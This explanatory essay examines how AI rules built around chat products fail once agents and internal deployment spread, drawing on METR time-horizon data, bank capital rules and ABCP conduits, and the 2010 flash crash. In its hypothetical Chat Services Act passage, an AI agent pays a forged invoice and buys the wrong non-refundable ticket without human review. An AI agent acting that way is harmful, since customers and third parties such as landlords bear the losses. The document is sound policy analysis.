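# How AI rules fitted to current business models fail when capabilities shift

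## What it means to fit a rule to a business model

Governments began writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) when companies were supplying it in a few familiar ways. A company trained a model, a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data, then offered it to the public as a chat product, rented it to other businesses over the internet, or published it for download. Many AI laws were written on the assumption that companies would use one of these arrangements. Their duties fall on whoever offers the service, begin on the day of release, or concern the text a person is about to read.

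A rule is fitted to a business model if its scope, trigger or duties make sense only while firms supply the technology as they did when lawmakers wrote the rule. Such a rule can work well for years, but it works less well once firms deploy the technology differently. With AI, this is now happening in at least two ways: some systems carry out long tasks with little supervision, and developers use powerful models inside their own companies. Banking, stock trading and other older industries went through similar changes, and some of their rules continued to work much better than others.

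### How a model reaches use

A model's deployment pattern is the route by which it comes into use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of British and EU regulation that Microsoft helped to fund, describes up to four parties along that route: a developer who trains the model, a firm that adapts it for a particular purpose, a user, and a recipient who feels the effects without helping to produce them. The study calls the adapting firm the "deployer", but the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses that word for the user, so calling the firm an "intermediary" avoids confusion.

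| Deployment pattern | Developer | Intermediary | User | Affected third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Runs the model and the app, and can see the exchanges | Usually none | Asks, reads the reply, decides what to do | Feels the effect of what the user then does |
| Hosted access through an API (a channel for requests between programs) | Runs the model on its own servers and can cut a customer off | Builds a product on the model | Deals with the intermediary, sometimes without knowing whose model it is | Can trace the harm to the intermediary, less easily to the developer |
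| Open-weight model | Publishes the trained parameters and cannot recall the copies | Anyone who downloads and alters the model | Often the same person as the intermediary | May find no firm to complain to |
| AI agent | Supplies the model, often with tools | May supply accounts, tools or payment links | Sets a goal and grants permissions | Receives the agent's messages, orders and payments directly |
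| Internal deployment | Builds, runs and uses the system | None | The developer's staff, or its other AI systems | Has no dealings with the system and may not know that it exists |

The rows overlap, since a company can sell an agent through a chat window and another can build one on hosted access or on downloaded weights. The agent is distinct because the user sets the goal, while the system picks the means, calls on tools or other AI systems, and then acts directly, for instance by making a payment. Reed and colleagues describe this as goal autonomy for the human and solution autonomy for the machine.

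*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a prototype, the system does real work. It often runs with fewer safeguards than the public version, and it may have permissions that no customer would get, such as changing the company's code or starting to train new models.

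Knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but has little idea what a bank or a travel firm will do with it, while the user knows the task but may not know the weaknesses. In a plain chat product, the developer knows a lot about both, which is one reason chat products are comparatively easy to regulate.

### Four choices in a rule

Anyone drafting a rule for AI has to decide whom it binds. That decision sets the regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms or activities the rule covers and those it does not. A drafter can draw the line around sellers, users, firms above a certain size, or everyone who performs some activity.

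A rule also needs a trigger, the event or measurement that starts a duty. In product law, the trigger is usually the first sale or release. Other triggers include a crossed threshold, a complaint, or an accident.

Rules also differ in what they measure. Lawmakers usually care about a risk that nobody can observe directly, so they pick a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training, the number of users, or the share of bad replies in a sample. A rule can also measure an outcome or a process. Regulators applying an outcome rule check whether the harm occurred, while those applying a process rule check whether the firm carried out the required testing, record-keeping and oversight. Reed and colleagues take the AI Act as a clear example of a process rule. They found that regulators' guidance and enforcement policies soften outcome rules in practice to something closer to due diligence,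 so these rules are less immune to changes in technology than they look.

The last choice is which human act the rule assumes, and drafters seldom write it down. A warning label assumes that someone will read it, and an approval step assumes that the approver understands what they are approving. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation in general assumes people know the risks of their activity and can control them, and that autonomous systems weaken both assumptions. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, make a related point about online life. A website or a bank used to need only to establish that a user was genuine. With agents, it also needs to know whom the software is acting for, what that person authorised it to do, and for how long.

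Whether a rule survives a shift in capabilities can depend on which human act it covers. The Dutch tax authority once used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. When the Dutch data protection authority objected, the tax authority replied, according to Reed and colleagues, that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The regulator rejected this defence because deploying such a system and using its output made the tax authority responsible. A rule that required a discriminatory decision by an individual official would not have applied.

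### A chat law and an unattended agent

Suppose a country passes a Chat Services Act. Operators of public chat services must start each conversation with a notice telling users that they are dealing with a machine that makes mistakes. They must also filter every reply for dangerous or unlawful content before displaying it. This is a reasonable rule for chat products because the operator is easy to find, the notice reaches the person who needs it, and the filter sits between the model and the reader.

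The operator now connects the same model to a browser, an inbox and a bank account. In a single message, a customer asks it to book a week in Lisbon for under 900 euros and pay the household bills as they arrive. Over the following month, the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week and pays a forged invoice from someone posing as the electricity company.

The Act still binds the operator, since the customer gave the instruction in a chat window, though even this would be open to argument if another firm had built the agent on hosted access and started it from a calendar entry. The trigger works only on Monday, because the payment three weeks later does not begin a conversation. The measure fails outright, because a filter that inspects replies will pass "Your electricity bill is paid", which contains nothing dangerous or unlawful, while the payment order goes to the bank and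 never appears as a reply.

The most serious problem is that both duties relied on a person to read the output and then decide whether to act on it. In the chat product, that person was a safeguard the law did not have to require. The agent moves the money first, and the customer reads about it afterwards, if at all. The forged invoice also harms people the notice was never going to reach, such as a landlord whose rent payment now bounces.

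Parliament could require the customer to confirm every payment. That would formally restore the missing act, but it would make the agent much less useful. The confirmation may also mean little in practice, since Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who approve a machine's suggestions will in time approve them without checking.

### Three ways of failing

The Chat Services Act could go wrong in three different ways, and the remedies differ.

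One is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms change the form of an activity but not its economic substance so that a lighter rule applies. The operator might remove the chat window, have users write to the model by email, and declare that it no longer runs a chat service. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pressure in finance, where rules that constrain the regulated sector drive business outside it. Lawmakers can respond with definitions based on substance and a regulator willing to enforce them.

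Drift occurs when customers find agents more useful than chat, firms build them to meet demand, and a growing share of the activity falls outside the Act. A version of this happened with the EU AI Act, when general-purpose models spread while the bill was still under negotiation. Anti-avoidance clauses do not address drift because nobody is avoiding anything, so someone has to notice the change and revise the Act's scope.

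The third failure is a misdirected duty, where the rule still applies and firms obey it, but it requires the wrong thing. The operator in the example can show every notice, filter every reply and pass every inspection in the same month that its agent pays the forged invoice. Reed and colleagues warn that governance could become "a performative exercise", with formal compliance but no real control. This failure is probably the hardest to detect, because the regulator's own figures look good. Widening the perimeter would only extend the useless duty to more firms.

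Arbitrage can be hard to tell from drift. A developer that keeps its best model in-house may escape duties that begin at release, but it may also have good commercial reasons for doing so. Kwon and Casper note that automating scarce expertise, including AI research, gives companies a strong incentive to use their most capable systems internally. Because the conduct looks the same from outside under either motive, a rule that works only against deliberate evasion would require evidence of intent that regulators rarely have.

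### Why lawmakers write for the market in front of them

Drafters have good reasons for fitting rules to current practice. The first is that regulators can see when a product enters the market, so they can tell when a duty tied to market entry applies. As Kwon and Casper point out, a public release produces user reports, press coverage, tests by independent researchers and scrutiny from competitors, whereas internal use produces none of these signals.

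Lawmakers also fit rules to current business models because features of those models are easier to measure. Two officials who check a release date, a user count or a count of arithmetic operations should get the same answer, whereas "dangerous autonomy" has no agreed unit. Firms want to know before they invest whether a law binds them, and courts are reluctant to punish conduct that the text did not clearly cover. A definition that describes existing products gives much more certainty than one broad enough to cover products nobody has built yet. Companies also already keep records around a launch, so a duty at that moment adds relatively little to their costs, and an agency with a small staff can inspect a few dozen releases a year more easily than it can watch continuous activity in every firm.

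Legislatures have alternatives to the market-entry model. Kwon and Casper contrast it with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing. Both regimes cover activity that the public never sees, but they require expert staff and legal powers of access. A legislature that declines to provide these may still do some good with a rule for chat products, provided it understands the rule's limited reach.

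### How fast the ground moves

The concern about such rules rests on the claim that AI capabilities change faster than law. One widely used measure of those capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

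In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with a long-run trend of six to seven months. If a statute takes two years from first draft to the date its first duties take effect, the horizon would grow roughly 11- to 16-fold over that period at the older pace, or about a hundredfold if the recent pace lasted.

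Individual time-horizon estimates deserve less trust than the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By 5 March a new model had reached about 12 hours, against five for the previous leader, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure was close to the original median, though it was measured on different tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,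 examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tenfold increases differ in difficulty, with the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The tasks are also narrow. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and automatically scored. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons for visual computer use, which an agent needs to navigate a booking site, were 40 to 100 times shorter. The models did worse on the tasks in the November update that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on work inside OpenAI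 and Google. At 80% success, Naam put the extrapolated horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The time horizon is useful to lawmakers mainly as a warning of how soon a rule may need to change, and it would make a poor legal trigger. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long a system runs unattended. A 50% success rate is far too low for software that pays bills, and the failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. Near its horizon, one model that METR tested always succeeded on about a third of tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Above all, the horizon does not measure what a system is permitted to do. An agent with access to a bank account raises the problem of the Chat Services Act even if the payment would take a person two minutes, but a model that can do a week of programming does not remove the human step that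 the law assumes, as long as an engineer really reads each change before it runs.

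## Bank capital rules and securitization, 1988 to 2010

The international capital rules that bank supervisors agreed on in 1988 suited banks that made loans and kept them. Within twenty years, large banks had put hundreds of billions of dollars of assets into securitization arrangements for which the same rules required little or no capital. Economists have since reconstructed the contracts, the amounts and the losses, so how the rules failed is unusually well documented.

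### A bank that keeps its loans

A bank lends mostly borrowed money. Its capital, the funding that comes from shareholders and past profits, absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Owners have a reason to keep capital low because they do not bear the damage that a bank's failure does to other banks and the wider economy, so regulators set a minimum.

The 1988 minimum came from Basel in Switzerland. The Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had formed a committee of bank supervisors in 1974 after the failure of the German bank Herstatt. As *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* recounts, the standards this small group negotiated soon became global ones. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually known as Basel I, told international banks to hold capital of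 at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. For a single loan the formula is:

capital = 8% × risk weight × exposure

The exposure is the amount lent, and the risk weight is a rough grade for the type of borrower. Loans to rich countries' governments had a weight of 0%, home mortgages 50%, and ordinary company loans 100%. A bank with $100 million of company loans therefore needed $8 million of capital, and one with $100 million of mortgages needed $4 million.

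The committee also wanted the framework to cover every promise that could cost a bank money later, such as a guarantee or an undrawn credit line. These promises do not appear on the balance sheet as loans, so the bank first multiplied the sum promised by a "conversion factor". A guarantee that stood in for a loan counted at 100%. A commitment to lend counted at 50% if it ran for more than a year and at zero otherwise. The committee acknowledged that it was using the longer term "as a proxy" for higher risk, and it considered the risk on short commitments too small to count.

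The zero capital charge on short-term commitments was sensible for the commitments banks usually made. When a company's credit line expires within a year, the bank gets an early chance to decline to renew it if the company is weakening. The zero charge did little harm as long as banks kept their loans on their own books, where the 8% capital requirement applied, and short-term commitments were only a small part of their business.

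### Inside a conduit

In a securitization, a bank pools loans and passes them to a separate legal entity, which sells securities to investors and pays them from the borrowers' repayments. If the investors really take on the risk, the bank stands to lose less and needs less capital, which is why regulators lowered its capital requirement.

Asset-backed commercial paper conduits had the form of a securitization but left most of the risk with the bank. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) describe how they worked in *Securitization without risk transfer*. Suppose a bank wants to move $100 million of company loans off its books. It sets up a conduit, a shell company that exists only to hold financial assets. The conduit buys the loans, which have three to five years to run, with money it raises by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU usually due within 30 days. The buyers are mainly money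 market funds, which hold very safe debt for savers who may want their cash back at any moment. When the paper falls due, the conduit sells new paper to repay the old. It must do this dozens of times before the borrowers finish repaying their loans.

In any given month, investors might not buy the new commercial paper. The bank covered this risk with a guarantee, and the type of guarantee determined how much capital it needed. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid investors whatever happened to the loans, and regulators treated this as equivalent to owning the loans. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank repaid investors only if the loans were not in default. On its face, a liquidity guarantee covered a temporary shortage of buyers and left the risk of bad loans with the investors.

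Banks defined default in a way that almost eliminated this difference. For rated assets, default usually meant a downgrade below investment grade, and for unrated ones it meant late payments above a set level. Both measures changed slowly, and rating agencies usually gave plenty of warning before a downgrade. Half of the outstanding paper had a maturity of 28 days or less, so an investor who saw trouble coming could decline to renew and collect full repayment from the bank before the assets counted as in default.

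For the $100 million of company loans, the capital requirement depended on the arrangement as follows.

| Arrangement | Conversion factor | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loans on the bank's own balance sheet | None needed | $8 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than a year | 50% | $4 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less, before the US change of 2004 | 0% | Nothing |
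| The same guarantee after the US change of 2004 | 10% | $0.8 million |

Acharya and colleagues give the same rates: about 8% for loans on the balance sheet, nothing for liquidity guarantees before 2004, and a tenth of the balance-sheet charge for those guarantees afterwards. Banks needed slightly more capital than the last two rows show, because most of these conduits also had a credit guarantee covering 5 to 10% of their assets. With a 10% guarantee, the bank would have needed $0.8 million before 2004 and about $1.5 million afterwards.

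The capital saving mattered because conduits earned so little. Acharya and colleagues assume that shareholders' money costs a bank five percentage points a year more than short-term borrowing, so avoiding $8 million of capital saves $400,000 a year. The few banks that published figures earned about 0.1% a year on their conduits, or $100,000 on a $100 million conduit. With a full capital requirement, that conduit would have lost $300,000 a year. This rough estimate leaves out running costs, but it suggests that few banks would have set up conduits if the capital rule had treated them like loans.

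### The American rule change of 2004

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in late 2001, having hidden debts in vehicles built much like conduits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, responded by reviewing how companies reported such vehicles, and the growth of conduits stalled. In January 2003 the board told companies to put a vehicle on their own balance sheets if they bore most of its risks or took most of its rewards. Banks that had to do this could again have to hold the full $8 million in capital.

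The accounting test gave banks one way to keep conduits off their balance sheets. It depended on who bore the conduit's expected loss, meaning the chance of default multiplied by the likely loss in a default. This figure was tiny because defaults had been rare. A bank could sell an outside investor a note that absorbed the expected loss, take the conduit off its balance sheet, and still guarantee nearly all the remaining risk. One industry group estimated that such notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets, or $100,000 on $100 million. Citibank restructured two large conduits this way, leaving less than $1 billion of its roughly $93 billion in conduit assets on its balance sheet.

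In October 2003 the four federal banking agencies also let banks ignore the accounting change when calculating risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve (2004) announced on 20 July 2004 that this treatment would become permanent. In return, the agencies required banks to hold capital against short-term liquidity guarantees for the first time, at the 10% conversion factor in the table.

In the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), which contains the joint rule, the agencies recognized that a bank giving such a guarantee takes on credit risk however short its term, because it buys assets out of the conduit at the first sign that their quality is slipping. They had proposed a conversion factor of 20%. Of the 13 letters they received, seven called this too high given the low losses so far, and six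 of those suggested 5 to 10%. One letter warned that American banks would lose ground to foreign competitors. The agencies largely agreed and chose 10%, adding that examiners had found this closer to the capital banks set aside internally for the same risk.

The rule was a large concession compared with the accounting change, but not a complete one. Regulators raised the capital charge on short guarantees from zero, denied the low rate to guarantees that could fund loans 90 days overdue, and refused a request to exclude conduits from the leverage ratio, a simple comparison of capital with total assets. American Banker's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules* reported that some people saw the interim version as a "relief package" for the conduit industry.

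Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. This was during a credit boom, so the timing alone is weak evidence that capital rules caused the growth. However, Acharya and colleagues found no similar rise in liquidity guarantees among mortgage lenders and structured-finance firms, which also sponsored conduits but faced looser capital rules.

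### Who bore the losses

To test whether capital rules were the motive, Acharya and colleagues collected reports from the rating agency Moody's on all 938 conduits it rated between 2001 and 2009. They combined these with the financial accounts of 126 American and European banks, nearly all with more than $50 billion in assets, and with records of 777,758 sales of commercial paper around the start of the crisis.

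Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. When a bank's equity ratio rose by one standard deviation, its exposure to such paper fell by about 40% of the average exposure. Acharya and colleagues found no such link for credit guarantees, which left a bank with almost the same risks but saved it no capital. This difference is hard to explain if banks simply wanted to offer their customers more funding. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and none of their banks sponsored conduits. Two countries are thin evidence that the stricter rule worked, but they had the same kind of banks and the same international accord as their neighbours.

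On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium that conduits paid over the Federal Reserve's overnight rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Money market funds stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Banks had to honour their guarantees and take the assets back at full value, which showed that they still carried the risk.

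By the end of 2008, no paper with a liquidity or credit guarantee had defaulted. Investors did worse where the guarantee was weaker. About 7% of the paper whose repayment the conduit could postpone defaulted, as did 17% of the paper from structured investment vehicles, a type of conduit that also issued longer-term debt without a guarantee. Across all types, investors in 97.5% of the paper got their money back.

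Acharya and colleagues estimate that the sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and the investors roughly $2 billion to $5 billion. They assumed loss rates of 5% and 15% because few conduits published their losses. State Street, an American bank, did report a loss, which works out at nearly 23% before tax. The split between banks and investors is much better established than the totals, since it depends mainly on who was repaid in full.

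Most large banks could have held capital against their conduits without much strain. If the 30 largest bank sponsors had held 8%, the requirement would have used up about 6% of their capital. It would have used up 80% of the capital of Sachsen Landesbank, a regional bank in Germany, which on 17 August 2007 became the first bank to need a rescue. Acharya and colleagues concede that an 8% requirement would not have covered every loss. They think its main effect would have been to stop banks from setting up conduits at all.

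### Why patches kept failing

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that business leaves regulated sectors because any effective rule penalizes firms inside the regulatory perimeter relative to those just outside it. Goodhart and the economist Avinash Persaud had proposed capital requirements that change with the state of the economy, and Goodhart applied the argument to this proposal too. Goodhart wrote that wherever regulators draw the line, critics will complain of unfair competition and more expensive loans, and will be partly right.

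Conduits are an unusual example of this because the assets moved outside the regulatory boundary but the risk stayed with the banks. Supervisors already had authority over the banks that had signed the guarantees. They could have required those banks to hold full capital against the guarantees, as Spain and Portugal did, without extending their reach to a new kind of firm.

Official capital ratios also became less reliable as banks adapted to them. Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. Acharya and colleagues use that observation to explain why banks' official capital ratios were only weakly linked to their conduit use, a link that could have been due to chance. A bank under pressure could use conduits to keep its official ratio steady, so the banks taking the most risk did not necessarily look weak. Between 2000 and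 2006, total assets at the banks they studied rose from 1.8 to 2.2 times risk-weighted assets, and a supervisor watching only the risk-weighted figure would have missed much of that growth.

Daniel Tarullo, who joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2009, thought the gaps in securitization rules were especially hard to close. In a passage quoted in Macroeconomic Resilience's *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Efficiency-Resilience Tradeoff* (2009), he wrote that attempts to plug them were "quickly and repeatedly overtaken by innovative arbitraging measures". This fits what happened in 2003, when banks restructured their conduits within months of the new accounting rule. Tarullo's remedy was a simple leverage ratio, which has no risk weights to exploit. Macroeconomic Resilience objected that such blunt rules are safer but inefficient. They also have gaps. American banks already faced a leverage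 test before the crisis, but they used the expected-loss notes to get around it, because the ratio was based on total assets and didn't count those that accountants allowed banks to leave out.

### The repairs after 2007

Two rule changes closed that gap most directly. In 2009 the American accounting board replaced its expected-loss test with one based on who controlled a vehicle and who had a significant stake in its gains or losses, so a bank could no longer keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling a small note. In January 2010 the banking agencies withdrew the exemption they had made permanent in 2004, so a bank that had to put a conduit on its balance sheet also had to hold capital against the conduit's assets. This came close to treating the bank and its conduit as a single firm, an idea that also appears in proposals to regulate AI companies as entities.

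Basel II, the successor to the 1988 accord, raised the conversion factor for short-term liquidity guarantees from zero to 20%, but in August 2007 only some European banks were using it, and American banks were still using the 1988 accord. Basel III, agreed in 2010, added an international leverage ratio and required banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive a month of withdrawals. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the American version widened the definition of a securitization exposure, which includes liquidity facilities, and set a minimum risk weight of 20%, however safe the underlying loans appear.

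In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to change the incentives of firms that securitize loans by directing regulators to make them keep a share of the credit risk, generally at least 5%. This requirement was also fitted to a business model, in which a lender makes loans and then passes them on. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the requirement did not bind the managers of a large class of funds that buy company loans on the open market. The court reasoned that the managers had never owned the loans, so they had not transferred them to anyone.

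Some countries have instead made avoidance unattractive without forbidding it. Borrowers can get round a cap on mortgage size by taking a second mortgage or borrowing abroad. According to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, several European countries discourage this by letting a lender repossess a home only under a first claim recorded in a domestic register. A loan made outside the rule is therefore effectively unsecured. The report calls legal prohibition of this kind undesirable, but suggests that the lesser evil may be for the central bank to cap mortgages at, say, 90% of a home's value, and to lower the cap if house prices seem to be rising out of control.

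Conduits were only one part of shadow banking, the wider business of borrowing short-term and lending long-term outside regulated banks. Quaglia, in *The Perils of International Regime Complexity in Shadow Banking*, calls the shadow banking reforms "feeble and piecemeal". That seems too harsh for conduits, since regulators removed their main capital advantage. It seems fairer for lenders with no bank behind them, because putting vehicles on their sponsors' balance sheets doesn't affect these lenders. Goodhart's argument also implies that stricter bank rules make such lenders more attractive.

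### How far the precedent carries

Much of this history was deliberate, which matters when using it to predict the fate of AI rules. Banks designed the guarantees around a line that supervisors had drawn. Calomiris (2009), in *Financial Innovation, Regulation, and Reform*, goes further, arguing that the capital rules for securitization invited this arbitrage "quite consciously". The 2004 rule supports this argument at least in part, since the agencies described the risk in print and then halved the capital charge they had proposed for it.

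Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives a different account in Brookings' *Regulatory Reform, Stability, and Central Banking* (2016), writing that the authorities had been "blind" to the build-up of bank-like risks outside legal banks. Both accounts can be true, because the American agencies knew what a single guarantee covered but lacked a sense of the total. They set the capital requirement for each guarantee from a record of low losses, which contained no month in which investors stopped funding most conduits at once. A bank that can easily afford to honour one guarantee can still be ruined by having to honour all of them together.

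In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2013), Tarullo said that shadow banking grew not only because of regulatory evasion but also because deeper capital markets lowered financing costs for many companies. This drift toward capital markets would have left a rule written for banks that keep their loans covering a shrinking share of lending, even if every bank had acted in good faith.

The case is therefore strong evidence that firms will arrange their affairs around a sharp threshold, such as one year for a guarantee or a fixed amount of computation for an AI model, when a lot of money depends on which side they are on. This can happen even when regulators are careful, as the Basel committee had asked for all off-balance-sheet activity to count. The Spanish and Portuguese rules show that regulators can avoid the problem by requiring capital against a risk whether it is on or off the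 balance sheet.

The securitization case is much weaker evidence about technical surprise. Examiners could read the contract for a short-term guarantee, and any banking lawyer could have explained the flaw in its definition of default. When an AI system gains an ability that its developer did not expect, there may be no such document, and not even a poor loss record from which to set a price. Stock trading is a somewhat closer comparison, because its regulators had to deal with faster machines as well as clever lawyers. Even though American bank regulators could read the contracts, they took from 1988 to 2004 to put any charge on short-term guarantees, and until 2010 to withdraw the exemption for conduit assets.

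## Stock-trading rules and high-frequency trading, 1988 to 2015

After the crash of October 1987, the rules for American stock trading relied on people who could step in when prices fell. Specialists on the exchange floor had a duty to keep trading orderly, and a large enough fall would halt every market for an hour or more while traders assessed the situation. By 2010, computers did much of the trading, often for firms that had no duty to keep it orderly. One afternoon that May, prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes without triggering a market-wide halt. These firms had grown in a market that a newer set of rules had helped to create, and unlike the banks with their conduits, they had not disguised what they were doing.

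### The specialist's duties

For decades the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigned each of its stocks to one specialist, and most trading in the stock took place on the exchange's floor. The specialist handled incoming orders, ran auctions and traded with the specialist firm's own money. Two duties governed specialists' trading for their firms, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The affirmative obligation required specialists to buy and sell, so far as practicable, in a way that kept the market fair and orderly. The negative obligation limited this trading to what that purpose reasonably required.

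In a falling market, an identifiable person on the trading floor, the specialist, was supposed to buy when others would not. This duty applied only "so far as practicable", and no specialist had enough money to hold up the price of a stock that everyone wanted to sell.

### Halts fixed in points

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23%. The next day, exchanges stopped trading in many stocks because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders, and several futures and options markets suspended trading without coordinating. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that planned trading halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

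In October 1988, the markets adopted circuit breakers, which would stop trading everywhere for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400. The SEC and CFTC intended them to give people time to find out what had happened and decide whether to buy, not to hold prices up.

In 1988 the two triggers equalled falls of about 12% and 20%, and the officials who proposed them expected quarterly reviews to keep them near those levels. The markets did not raise them until 1997, and then only to 350 and 550 points. Because the triggers were fixed in points and the Dow had risen so much, a fall of just 4.5% was enough to reach the first one at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour, prices fell quickly once it resumed, and the second trigger closed the market 30 minutes early with the Dow down about 7%.

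Exchanges and regulators agreed that a 7% fall had not justified closing the market. In 1998 they moved the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30% and relaxed the rules for the late afternoon so that trading could usually finish at the normal time. The 1997 halts were still the only ones when the market fell in May 2010.

### Regulation NMS and the new traders

In 2001 American exchanges finished replacing fractions with prices in cents. The smallest usual gap between a stock's buying and selling price fell from a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, to one cent. Dealers earning so little per share had to trade far more shares with far less labour, which favoured computers.

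Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, favoured them further. Its best-known part, Rule 611 (the order-protection rule), restricts "trade-throughs", in which one venue fills an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying. Suppose a share is offered at $10.02 on exchange A and at $10.00 on exchange B. If a buy order arrives at A, the exchange can't simply fill it at $10.02. It can match B's price, send the order to B, or return it to the customer.

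Rule 611 protects only automated quotes. If an exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to answer incoming orders, its rivals can declare "self-help" and stop routing orders to it, so a floor trader who needed half a minute to find a buyer could no longer hold up the rest of the market. The rule also made it easier to start an exchange, since a newcomer whose price was best by one cent could attract orders from customers who had never heard of it. By 2010, trading in the same stocks was spread across many exchanges, about 32 active dark pools (private venues that do not display orders to the public), and more than 200 brokers that filled orders internally.

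High-frequency trading firms linked these venues. They placed and cancelled orders at great speed, held shares very briefly, and tried to end each day holding almost none. One firm could make more than a million trades in a day. The CFTC and SEC cited estimates that such firms accounted for at least half of stock trading, although "high-frequency trading" had no settled definition. Many supplied quotes much as specialists had, but firms not registered as market makers had no obligation to keep quoting when prices fell.

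Meanwhile, exchanges were loosening the duties of firms that had registered as market makers. Since 1987, rules had required market makers' quotes to be "reasonably related to the prevailing market". In 2007 exchanges asked to delete this requirement because competition and automation had made it less useful and Regulation NMS now protected investors against bad prices. After the deletion, a market maker who wanted to stop trading could post a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy a $40 share for one cent, and still comply with the duty to quote continuously. This is a clear case of the misdirected duty described earlier, because a firm could obey the rule without offering the market anything.

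The NYSE replaced its specialists in 2008 with designated market makers. They had to quote at the best national price for a certain share of the day, but they no longer had the negative obligation.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

By 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow was down about 2.5%, mainly because of worries about European government debt. Buyers were becoming scarce for E-Mini futures, which track the S&P 500 and trade electronically at CME in Chicago. Waiting buy orders for them had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. The sequence that follows comes from the summary of the SEC and CFTC staff's final report, reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

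At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. It used a program that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier, similar sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

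High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first orders. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had accumulated, and the E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. They were also trading heavily with one another, which raised the volume, and the selling program used volume to measure how much the market could absorb. If traders pass 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 10,000 to the volume, and a program set to sell 9% of volume sells about 900 more even though no new buyer has appeared.

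Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The value of waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, under 1% of the morning level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because further orders could have set off a cascade of sales. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover.

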